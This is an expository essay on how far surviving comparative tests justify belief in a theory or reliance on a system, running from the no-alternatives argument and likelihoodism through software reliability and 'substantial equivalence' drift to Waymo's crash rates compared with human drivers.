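Dawid and colleagues prove that step 4 follows from a few assumptions. They assume that the failed search bears on the theory's adequacy only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of how difficult the problem is. They also assume that more alternatives never make a failed search or the existing theory's adequacy more likely, and that in at least some possible cases they make both less likely. The last assumption is that nobody is certain the number of alternatives is infinite.

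The proof doesn't show how *much* support the failure provides. Suppose theory T has either one alternative or nine, with equal probability. Suppose also that exactly one of the candidates is adequate, and that each has the same chance of being the one. T then has a probability of 1/2 if there is one alternative and 1/10 if there are nine, which averages to 0.30 before anyone searches. The effect of finding nothing depends on the search:

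| Search | Chance of finding nothing if there is one alternative | Chance of finding nothing if there are nine | Probability that T is adequate after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Feeble | 95% | 90% | 0.31 |
| Equally likely to be thorough or feeble | 77.5% | 50% | 0.34 |

The thorough search provides real support, but the feeble one would probably have found nothing whether or not a rival existed. In the last row, failing to find a rival raises the probability that T is adequate from 0.30 to 0.34 and the probability that the search was feeble from 0.50 to 0.73, so the scientists mainly learn that they may not be very good at finding alternatives.

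Dawid and colleagues include a variable for difficulty, which covers how hard the problem is, how clever the scientists are and what resources they have. They concede that a failed search for rivals may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for current science than that the theory is adequate. To rely on the argument, scientists would have to show that difficulty isn't the better explanation of their failure to find a rival.

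The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. Suppose that easy problems always have one alternative and hard problems always have nine, perhaps because fields with little data are both hard to work in and open to many theories. If the search is thorough for easy problems and feeble for hard ones, failing to find an alternative makes it more likely that the problem is hard and so has nine alternatives. The probability that T is adequate then falls from 0.30 to 0.26. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (Herzberg 2014) proves a more general version of the theorem, but no valid version could make the failure support T in this case.

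The starting estimate of the number of alternatives can matter even more than the search. If the choice were between 99 alternatives and 999, the best possible search could not raise the probability of T above 1%. Tushar Menon objects that the argument provides significant support only if one chooses implausible starting probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that suitable probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't convince empiricists unless they already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests.

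Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives to a new theory from its field's track record. If similar theories in the same research programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, they probably had few alternatives, since scientists would otherwise have been lucky to pick the right ones so often. The new theory can then be expected to have few alternatives too. Stanford uses the same method but reaches the opposite conclusion, looking at occasions when scientists missed an alternative instead of occasions when their existing theory went on to succeed. Both arguments need past cases that resemble the present one, and a theory that no experiment can yet test may not resemble earlier theories that were tested.

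The argument is also more convincing for general claims than for detailed ones. According to Dawid and colleagues, particle physicists were confident from the 1980s that only some version of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data. They expected to see signs of it at the Large Hadron Collider, but they did not especially trust any one version, because they knew of several.

### When eliminating rivals is enough

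The earlier calculation shows what it takes for the survivor to be more likely true than false:

P(T)·P(x | T) > P(R)·P(x | R) + P(U)·P(x | U)

When a known rival fails, only the term for R shrinks. To justify believing T, we must also make the term for U small, either by finding a test that the unstated alternatives would probably fail or by showing that they are probably all false.

The foil test described earlier takes the first approach. Suppose only the front of the foil gets wet, a result with a probability of just 0.05 under U, and the other figures are the same as in the first case. The probability of condensation then rises from 0.30 to 0.89, even though U still started at 0.4. A severe test in Mayo's sense can therefore succeed where beating the pipe hypothesis did not.

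The other approach requires evidence about the list itself. A homeowner could ask a builder to write down every cause he thinks possible before he opens a wall, and then check whether the real cause was on the list. If it was on the list in 95 out of 100 similar houses, a starting probability of 0.05 for U would be reasonable, and eliminating the pipe would leave condensation at 0.86. One can check a search in the same way, by giving the searchers problems whose answers someone else already knows and counting how many they find. Without such a check, failing to find another rival is weak evidence that none exists.

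Davey's *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (2024) builds a requirement of this kind into inference to the best explanation. Davey would allow the inference only when someone has certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, so the inference would come relatively late in an inquiry. That would deal with Mayo's case of the unopposed first explanation.

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, goes further and argues that justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with others at all. This seems too strong, because a known rival can be as much of a threat as an unknown one. Van Fraassen imagines someone who thinks that one of six horses will probably win a race and that horse No. 1 is the best of them. Horse No. 1 may still be more likely to lose than to win, so even with a complete list of rivals, one must eliminate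 enough of them.

Neither approach is currently available for a theory about all of space and time. Roberts's alternatives would pass every test so far, and nobody knows how often lists of fundamental theories have contained the truth. Musgrave would believe the best-tested theory anyway, until someone found a fault in it. But the failures of its known rivals don't show that the theory is more likely true than false.

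## Belief, acceptance and reliance

Scientists use many theories that they couldn't show to be probably true, so beating the known rivals might still justify something weaker than belief. Laudan separated acceptance from belief in his 1981 paper on scientific progress, long before his exchange with Mayo. He rejected the common assumption that scientists need grounds for believing a theory before they may accept it, and pointed out that they often accept theories well before the evidence warrants belief, if it ever does.

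He also denied that science could rationally aim at true theories. He argued that we don't know how to reach that goal, couldn't recognise it if we had reached it, and can't tell whether we are getting closer. He still held that every theory is true or false and makes claims about real things, but he thought we have no good grounds for saying which are true.

On this view, acceptance has its own standards. A biologist in Stalin's Soviet Union might have helped his career by accepting Lysenko's theories, but Laudan says this is not a sound reason to accept them. He also separates accepting a theory from *pursuing* it, which means working on it to see what it can do. He thought it was reasonable in the sixteenth century to pursue Copernicus's theory, but not yet to accept it as the best available account of the cosmos.

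Comparative survival is therefore too strict a condition for pursuit, since a promising new theory may not yet have passed any test that its rivals failed. It suits acceptance in Laudan's sense much better, because calling a theory "the best available account" already compares it with its rivals.

### Success without truth

Many philosophers think a theory's success is evidence of its truth. Hilary Putnam said that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. On this view, theories that are roughly true and describe things that really exist would usually succeed, and scientific theories do succeed, so they are probably roughly true.

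Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) attacked this argument. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked well in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of facts. A theory trusted for passing tests that its rivals fail would have a similar record.

Laudan's historical cases include both unsuccessful theories about things that exist and successful theories about things that don't. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of chemistry did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it. Meanwhile, physicists explained the attraction between oppositely charged bodies by supposing that an electrical fluid collects on their surfaces. The theory was successful, but there is no such fluid. He adds that a theory can't be even nearly true if the main things it describes don't exist.

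These cases show that success doesn't guarantee truth. They are weaker evidence against the claim that success makes truth more *likely*, because testing that claim requires comparing how often successful and unsuccessful theories turned out to be true. Laudan acknowledged that a proper test would require examining much more history than he could cover.

The cases also do not undermine narrower claims. The evidence that oppositely charged bodies attract each other remained good after physicists abandoned the fluid theory of electricity, just as the evidence that starlight bends could remain good if Einstein's theory were replaced.

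### Acceptance as van Fraassen understands it

Van Fraassen also separates acceptance from belief, but his version of acceptance includes more belief than Laudan's. In his view, someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working with it, but needn't believe its claims about things nobody can observe. A physicist in the 1830s could have accepted the electrical fluid in this sense by believing that charged bodies would always behave as if it existed.

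Believing that a theory is empirically adequate is still believing a lot, because such a theory must be right about every observable event, including future ones. Comparative survival can't establish this, since the winner may have failed tests that its rivals failed too. Even if the theory has passed every test so far, a rival that nobody has thought of might fit the same results and correctly predict future events that the theory gets wrong.

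Relying on a theory requires less than accepting it in van Fraassen's sense. Engineers design bridges using Newtonian mechanics, which they know is false. They can rely on it because they have good evidence that its errors are far too small to matter in a bridge. That evidence would be just as good if no other theory of mechanics had ever failed a test.

### Royall's three questions

*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2018) quotes the statistician Richard Royall, who separated three questions that people often confuse: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence about one hypothesis versus another. Royall thought that belief requires prior probabilities, meaning how probable each hypothesis was before the observation, and that action depends on how often a rule leads to mistakes and sometimes on how serious the mistakes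 are.

He answered the question about evidence with the *law of likelihood*. An observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The earlier odds of 18 to 1 for condensation over a leaking pipe were such a ratio.

One of Royall's examples concerns a new medical treatment that succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. Researchers want to compare the hypothesis that it works 80% of the time with the hypothesis that it works 20% of the time:

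(0.8 / 0.2)⁹ × (0.2 / 0.8)⁸ = 4

So the result favours a success rate of 80% over one of 20% by 4 to 1, which Royall calls weak evidence. But neither rate is plausible. Nine or fewer successes would occur in only about 1% of such trials if the treatment worked 80% of the time, and nine or more would occur in about 0.3% if it worked 20% of the time.

Mayo objects that Royall's law never lets anyone infer a hypothesis. It gives only a ratio comparing two hypotheses, and both may be unlikely. Royall doesn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks it is futile to ask whether an observation is good evidence for a single hypothesis.

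He is equally untroubled by another odd consequence. Suppose someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This was certain to happen if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, but had a probability of 1/52 if the pack is normal. The card therefore favours the trick pack over a normal one by 52 to 1. A four of clubs would have favoured a pack of 52 fours of clubs by the same margin. Mayo gives the trick-pack hypothesis a severity of zero, the same as the hypothesis the man made up to fit his ten coin tosses.

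Royall replies that critics confuse evidence with belief. The card is strong evidence for the trick pack over a normal one, but it may not be strong enough to overcome our initial doubts. For example, if there were one pack of 52 aces of diamonds for every million normal packs, the odds after seeing the card would still be about 19,000 to 1 against the trick pack.

Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, argues that this defence has a drawback, because comparisons of likelihood then can't guide belief or action without prior probabilities. In the example of the pack of cards, suppose someone adopts the rule "believe the favoured hypothesis once the ratio reaches 50". She will conclude that every normal pack is a trick pack as soon as she turns over one card. She could raise the threshold to 1,000, but the rule would then fail in the same way for a pack of 2,000 different cards.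 If she sets a higher threshold for trick packs because they are rare, she is using a prior probability.

Gandenberger (2014), in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist*, claims to prove that no rule based only on likelihoods meets the minimum requirements for deciding which hypotheses to commit ourselves to. In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications* (2015), he also finds fault with the other schools of statistics. He says a method should be consistent with what the data mean as evidence, guide belief or action directly, and use only inputs grounded in evidence. He argues that likelihood methods don't provide this guidance, that Bayesian methods use ungrounded priors, and that frequentist methods, which judge a procedure by its error probabilities, aren't consistent with what the data mean as evidence. Mayo would reject this criticism of frequentist methods, because she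 denies that likelihoods capture everything that matters about evidence. Gandenberger himself favours wider use of Bayesian methods.

A ratio can still support a *comparative* belief. If the cellar owner thought condensation and a leak equally plausible at first, odds of 18 to 1 make condensation 18 times as probable as a leak. She can say this without assigning a probability to the causes she hasn't thought of. Comparative survival gives less information than the ratio, because it records only which theory passed and which failed. So it can support, at most, a belief that the winner is more probable than the loser, and only for someone who didn't already think the loser much more plausible.

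Acting on the winner of a comparison can be a serious mistake. The philosopher Ian Hacking put forward the law of likelihood in 1965 and later rejected it, partly because of a case about captured tanks. The enemy numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and we capture one at random, number 2176. If there are N tanks, the chance of capturing that one is 1/N, provided N is at least 2176. Under the law, the best-supported total is therefore 2176. But this is also the smallest total the evidence allows, so an army that planned for it would be relying on the most optimistic possibility. Even if there were 43,520 tanks, we would capture one numbered 2176 or lower 5% of the time.

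### A pass that leaves a student probably unprepared

Belief can also come apart from testing when a test is quite good. The Bayesian philosopher Colin Howson devised an example about a disease, which Mayo retold with students. In a certain group, 99.9% are unprepared for college. Prepared students always pass the admissions test, and unprepared students pass 5% of the time. A student called Mary, chosen at random from the group, passes. For 100,000 such students, the expected results are:

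| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 100 | 0 |
| Unprepared | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Howson concludes that Mary is probably unprepared, because 4,995 of the 5,095 students who pass (98%) are unprepared. He thinks this probability is what everyone really wants to know from a test.

Mayo answers that passing the test hardly shows that Mary is unprepared. On Howson's reading, the verdict is "unprepared" whether she passes or fails, so she cannot show that she is ready. The claim that she is unprepared has therefore not passed a severe test. Mayo also objects to judging Mary by the other students in her group. If Mary had come from a suburb where only half the students were unprepared, the same score would have made the probability that she was unprepared just 5%.

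By the definition of severity used so far, the claim that Mary *is* prepared passes with a severity of 0.95, because an unprepared student would have failed 95% of the time. Mayo avoids endorsing that claim. She says in a footnote that the test is too coarse to show how large a deficiency it would detect. But the example allows only two possibilities, prepared and unprepared, so it is hard to see why the test's coarseness matters here.

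Royall's distinction resolves much of the disagreement. The pass favours readiness by 20 to 1 and raises the probability that Mary is ready from 0.1% to 2%. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes Royall as saying that it is "simply and unequivocally wrong" to treat a positive test as evidence *against* a disease, even if the disease remains improbable. The same applies to Mary's pass. A careful Bayesian would agree that the pass is evidence of readiness but say it isn't enough.

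Howson's figure is the relevant one for a college deciding whom to admit, because if it admitted everyone who passed, 98 out of every 100 would be unprepared. Mayo allows that Howson's approach might give sensible average losses over many such bets, though she thinks it is a poor way to find out about Mary. So passing a severe test doesn't always justify belief either, at least when we know that the claim is true of very few people in the group. Nobody has figures like these for theories of gravity, so Mayo's refusal to use prior probabilities is much easier to defend there.

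Mary is still a better choice than anyone who failed, since none of those students is prepared. If the college has to fill a place from this group, it should choose her, but it should not count on her being ready and would do better to test her again. If an unprepared student's results are independent from one test to the next, the probability that Mary is unprepared falls to 71% after a second pass and 11% after a third.

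### Why should past survival matter next time?

Colleges that use admissions tests assume that the results tell them something about a student's future work. Popper could not easily say the same about tests of theories, because he denied that a theory's record tells us how it will perform. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) asked how it could then be rational to rely on a theory's predictions.

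Salmon, a philosopher of science, first put the challenge to Popper at a London colloquium in 1965, arguing that science either uses induction or lacks predictive content. John Watkins replied in Popper's defence that scientific reasoning involves no induction but can still provide a basis for rational prediction.

*Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes the main passage of Salmon's argument. If a generalisation has passed every test, Popper can conclude only that nobody has refuted it. The test reports describe past events, so nothing about the future follows from them. The generalisation does imply something about the future, but so do others with the same record. "The dehumidifier always keeps the wall dry" and "the dehumidifier keeps the wall dry until next March" have survived the same tests so far. Popper might prefer the bolder claim because it would be easier to refute, but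 this doesn't explain why the owner should rely on it and leave her papers in the cellar in April.

*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) defends Popper with the example of aircraft design, which on the Popperian view proceeds by conjecture and criticism, without induction. Engineers choose a design that agrees with the best available theories of aerodynamics, which they keep because those theories have stood up to criticism. They may test components in a wind tunnel, and they install a flight recorder to make the fault easier to find if something goes wrong.

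This is a fair description of how engineers find mistakes, but it doesn't answer Salmon. A passenger wants to know whether passing wind-tunnel tests makes the plane less likely to crash tomorrow. If it does, the past is a guide to the future, which Popper denied, and if it doesn't, the tests give her no reason to board. Musgrave's defence of believing the best-tested theory doesn't help her much either, because he holds that a good reason for believing something needn't show that it is true, or even probably true.

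A follower of Popper could answer that we have to act on some theory, and it would be perverse to choose one that has done worse in tests. That is reasonable when we have to choose, but the passenger doesn't have to and could stay at home.

Severe tests happened in the past too, so Mayo also has to assume that new cases will resemble the tested ones. Even if we grant everyone this assumption, what we can expect depends on the record. If a plane has completed nearly all of its many flights safely, we can expect it to complete nearly all similar flights safely, but if we know only that it did better than another plane, we can expect only that it will do better again.

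### When using neither is an option

The cellar owner can now decide about the family papers. Suppose that moving them to the cellar would free a room upstairs, which is worth 10 to her. She would have to rely on a dehumidifier to keep them dry, and if it failed, she would lose papers worth 1,000. Dehumidifier A fails in 2% of cases and dehumidifier B in 20%. The expected value of each option is its average result over many such cases:

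| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Use A | 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 | −10 |
| Use B | 10 − 0.20 × 1,000 | −190 |
| Use neither and leave the papers upstairs | 0 | 0 |

The owner should use neither A nor B, even though A is far better, failing only a tenth as often. She should choose A only if she must use one of the two, perhaps because builders need every room upstairs. B's failure rate doesn't affect whether A is good enough. If B failed 90% of the time, A's advantage would be much larger, but A would still be worth −10.

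A dehumidifier is worth using only if it fails in less than 1% of cases, because at 1% the expected loss (0.01 × 1,000) equals the benefit of 10. This threshold depends on the benefit, the loss from failure and the value of doing without. If the roof leaked and doing without, which means leaving the papers upstairs, had an expected value of −50, A would be the best of the three options. Doing without can also be risky, so she has to assess it as carefully as the other two.

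The example also shows that believing a system will work is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasonably relying on it. The owner can be 98% sure that A will work and still be wrong to trust it with the papers. But in a flood, if running a pump cost 10, it would make sense for her to run it even if it had only a 30% chance of saving the papers and she didn't believe it would work.

Finding the better of two products usually takes much less testing than showing that it is good enough. If the owner ran A and B side by side and they failed independently, it would take about 26 trials, on average, to get five in which only B failed. If A never failed alone in those trials, the claim that A is better would have a severity of 0.97, as in the earlier comparison of surveyors. To show with a severity of 0.95 that A fails less than 1% of the time, she would need 299 trials of A without a failure.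 A actually fails 2% of the time, so it would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting through them.

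## Comparative tests of engineered systems

The claim that a dehumidifier fails less than 1% of the time is much easier to test than a theory of gravity. If the claim is false, the machine fails at least 1% of the time, and a tester can calculate how often such a machine would complete a given number of trials without failing. She doesn't need to list everything that could go wrong with it, so the catch-all isn't a problem for this test.

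A system's failure rate depends on the conditions in which people use it. A dehumidifier that works well in a cool cellar may fail in a hot attic, so its failure rate means little unless the tester says where and how people will use it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make the same point about computer programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reporting that they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another.

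Engineers must also decide how to measure failure. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the probability that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system fails when called on. For flight controls, failures per flight may be more informative than failures per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing.

### Better than a rival, and good enough

Suppose a laboratory exposes two smoke alarms, A and B, to 300 test fires each. A fails to sound in 2 fires and B in 30. If the alarms were equally reliable, each of the 32 failures would be as likely to be A's as B's, and A would have two or fewer only about once in 8 million such comparisons. The claim that A is better has therefore passed a very severe test.

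A's own failure rate is less certain. An alarm that fails in 2.1% of fires has a 5% chance of failing no more than twice in 300. The laboratory can therefore claim with a severity of 0.95 only that A's failure rate is below about 2.1%, roughly three times the observed rate. If 10,000 of these alarms were each exposed to one fire a year, a 2.1% failure rate would mean that 210 of them failed to sound.

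Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If A had sounded every time, the highest rate p still compatible with the result at this level would be the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1%. B's results don't appear in either calculation.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

When a product never fails in testing, the 95% limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. To claim a rate ten times lower, engineers need ten times as many trials:

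| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

The last row is a real requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil airliners. They don't think this is excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

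They approach the problem as Bayesians. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 114 years.

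Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so engineers remove those and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

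An observer with good reason to trust the program before testing it would need less evidence. But Littlewood and Strigini find the usual reasons too weak for such extreme claims:

- *A successful method.* If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems out of n, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next one will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still an 8% chance that the next system will fall short.
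- *Several versions.* Separate teams can write different versions of a program, so that one covers for another's mistakes. But some inputs are difficult for everyone, and the versions tend to fail on the same ones.
- *Mathematical proof.* A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

Some researchers conclude that even if engineers built an extremely reliable system, nobody would know until people had used it for a very long time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises the difficulty of demonstrating such extreme reliability this way.

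One solution is to design the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can support a claim of that failure rate, and separate safety mechanisms can provide the remaining protection.

### Replacing a system with one that seems better

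Another reason to trust a new system is that it improves on an old one with a long record. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a product that starts with ordinary reliability could, in principle, eventually become extremely reliable. Engineers would change only a few weak parts in each generation, show by testing that the new parts are better, and leave each generation in use long enough to build up a convincing record.

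Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that was not designed to bear it. Software is even less predictable. In some large systems, reliability stops improving after a long series of fixes, because each further fix is as likely to do harm as good.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated what a good predecessor can show. Suppose an assessor is certain that an old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and is 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. The worst average failure rate compatible with these beliefs is

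0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

This is about a hundred times the old system's limit. The assessor has not said how bad the new system might be if it is worse, so the calculation assumes it would then fail every time.

That assumption is extreme, but a little testing corrects most of it. The next table also allows for a 1% doubt about whether the old system really meets its limit:

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case average failure rate |
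|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

Ten successful tests rule out a system that nearly always fails, and that possibility accounted for most of the risk. But further testing can't bring the worst case below 0.001, because the assessor believes the old system may be no better than that limit and the new system may be no better than the old one. To get below the limit, the assessor would need to know more about the old system, for example that it has a good chance of containing no faults.

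Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a seemingly cautious assumption can lead to too optimistic an assessment. An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might start by giving it the same range of possible failure rates, then update on the test results. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time, and the new one passes ten tests. If the new system had the same two possible rates, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the bad one, and its expected failure rate would now be about 0.05%. But suppose the engineers had improved a bad system enough that it failed only 10% of the time. Such a system would pass ten tests about 35% of the time, so the expected failure rate would now be about 2.6%. The new system is never worse in the second case than in the first, but passing the same tests is much less reassuring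 because its faults are harder to detect.

Confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one reduces the testing needed only when that confidence is very strong. In one example, an assessor who is certain of this can claim a failure rate of 2.6 per 100,000 after 100,000 failure-free tests, whereas a standard calculation that ignores the old system would require about 175,000. If the assessor is only 90% confident, the same 100,000 tests support a claim of 11.4 per 100,000, which the standard calculation reaches after about 40,000. The first method gives a worst-case average and the standard one a 99% limit, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that believing a new system is probably better is a poor substitute for testing it.

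An apparent improvement can make a system worse in ordinary ways. A new component can meet its specification more reliably than the old one did, but if the specification is wrong, the whole system may become less reliable. A trusted component can also end up in a harsher environment. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the inertial platform, a navigation unit that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

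### Substantial equivalence and drift

Some regulators rely on such comparisons. Littlewood and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, a simplified route to market for medical devices. A manufacturer must show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law similarly requires that a change leave the system at least as safe as before.

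Such a rule makes sense when the reference system has a good record. If doctors have used a pump for years and carefully recorded its failures, a manufacturer that changes only the casing shouldn't have to repeat every trial. But equivalence shows only that the new device is about as reliable as the earlier one. If nobody measured the earlier device's reliability, a patient can't learn from the equivalence how often the new one will fail.

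Two devices that look alike and do the same job may still fail at different rates, so the criteria for calling them equivalent also matter. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They asked, for instance, whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically and one that carries out the pilot's commands electronically are similar enough for experience with one to count in favour of the other.

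Even when assessors compare failure rates directly, they have to allow a margin, because no finite test can show that a new product is exactly as good as an old one. If both have a true failure rate of 1%, a laboratory needs more than 30,000 trials of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out with the usual 95% confidence that the new one fails 1.2 times as often as the old one.

A margin of 1.2 seems harmless for one replacement. But suppose each generation becomes the reference system for the next. After n generations, the rule allows a failure rate of

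original rate × 1.2ⁿ

The permitted failure rate doubles after four generations and is about 6.2 times the original after ten. A product that started with a failure rate of 1% could fail 6.2% of the time without ever breaking the rule. With a margin of 1.05, the tenth generation could still fail about 1.6 times as often as the original.

These are limits on what the rule allows, and actual products may stay far from them. If engineers are trying to improve reliability, most generations will probably be more reliable than the last. The danger is greater when their goal is something else, such as cutting costs, and each saving makes the product slightly less reliable. Every comparison may then look acceptable because each decline is too small for the test to detect.

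Regulators can prevent drift by comparing every generation with the *original* system. The tenth generation could then be at most 1.2 times as bad as the first, provided the test was good enough to enforce the margin. Regulators could also set a maximum failure rate, which would work even if the original system had been poor.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis are one of the strongest cases for judging a system by comparison, because human driving is unusually well measured. But comparing the two fairly still takes a lot of work.

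*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covers test vehicles from 2014 to 2017. They averaged one accident every 42,017 miles, compared with about one every 500,000 miles for conventional cars. On these figures, the test vehicles had about twelve times as many accidents per mile.

But California required companies testing these vehicles to report damage of any amount, while human drivers typically had to report a crash only if it caused at least $1,000 of damage (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Drivers also never reported more than half of US crashes in 2019 to the police. An earlier study by Teoh and Kidd counted only crashes that probably met the threshold for reporting to the police, and found that Google's self-driving cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers.

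In the 2026 study, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh and colleagues examined Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project. They began with 977 incidents that companies had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 159 such crashes, including doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

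They then compared these 64 crashes in about 50 million miles with roughly 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. They left out motorways because the driverless cars didn't use them. The study is a preprint that has not completed peer review.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
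| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With non-fatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | Too few to say |

The first row supports both kinds of conclusion. Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers, and 64 crashes are enough to show that the cars' rate was below about 1.6 per million miles. Comparison with the human rate shows that 1.6 is low, which would be hard to judge from the number alone.

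The result doesn't depend on Waymo having chosen safer cities either. Human crash rates ranged from 2.4 per million miles in San Francisco to 4.6 in Phoenix, but when they are weighted by where Waymo drove, its crash rate is still about 67% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure was based on only two crashes.

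Other studies using different methods agree. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 79% fewer injury crashes. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of the latest cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. However, the studies are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same miles and the IIHS researchers had to take the mileage from Waymo's own reports.

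A human baseline is also difficult enough for a bad system to fail. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times every 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. It might have looked quite good if it had been compared only with another experimental system.

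The baseline also helps prevent drift, because it doesn't get worse when a company releases worse software. But a record built up over several years covers older versions, so it supports trust in a new version only if that version is no worse.

Human driving is also often the passenger's alternative, so the comparison partly covers the option of using neither of two products, but it doesn't cover every alternative. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the human standard is too low, and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Taking a driverless taxi instead of a bus may therefore increase a passenger's risk. The article also objects that crash figures leave out other dangers, such as driverless cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles.

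Teoh and colleagues say that having a lower crash rate than humans does not make driverless cars "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a careful driver may be much safer than average. The injury figures also slightly understate the risk to a Waymo passenger, because nearly half of the company's cars in these crashes were empty. The results may not apply to other companies or to new cities.

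Less careful comparisons are common. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that companies generally compare their systems with average human driving rather than with similar vehicles or drivers. Tesla, for example, reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised driving system switched on, compared with 0.7 million for a US benchmark. But a person is supervising the system, so the figure describes their combined performance and can't show how the system would do alone.

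The overall result can also hide a weakness in one kind of situation. Cyclists, for example, can't conclude much from the 68%, because Waymo's cars were involved in only three qualifying crashes with them. The data are compatible with a rate well below that of human drivers or more than three times as high.

Fatal crashes are rarer still. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 of them, so there was a 33% chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no better than human drivers. The claim that Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate therefore has a severity of only 0.67. To raise it to 0.95, the cars would have had to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

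They have since driven much further. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 total about 271 million miles, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the company would expect from human drivers, or roughly 3 instead of 58. If the company's counts and benchmark are right, this is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but it doesn't separate deaths from injuries.

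## What a comparative AI safety score measures

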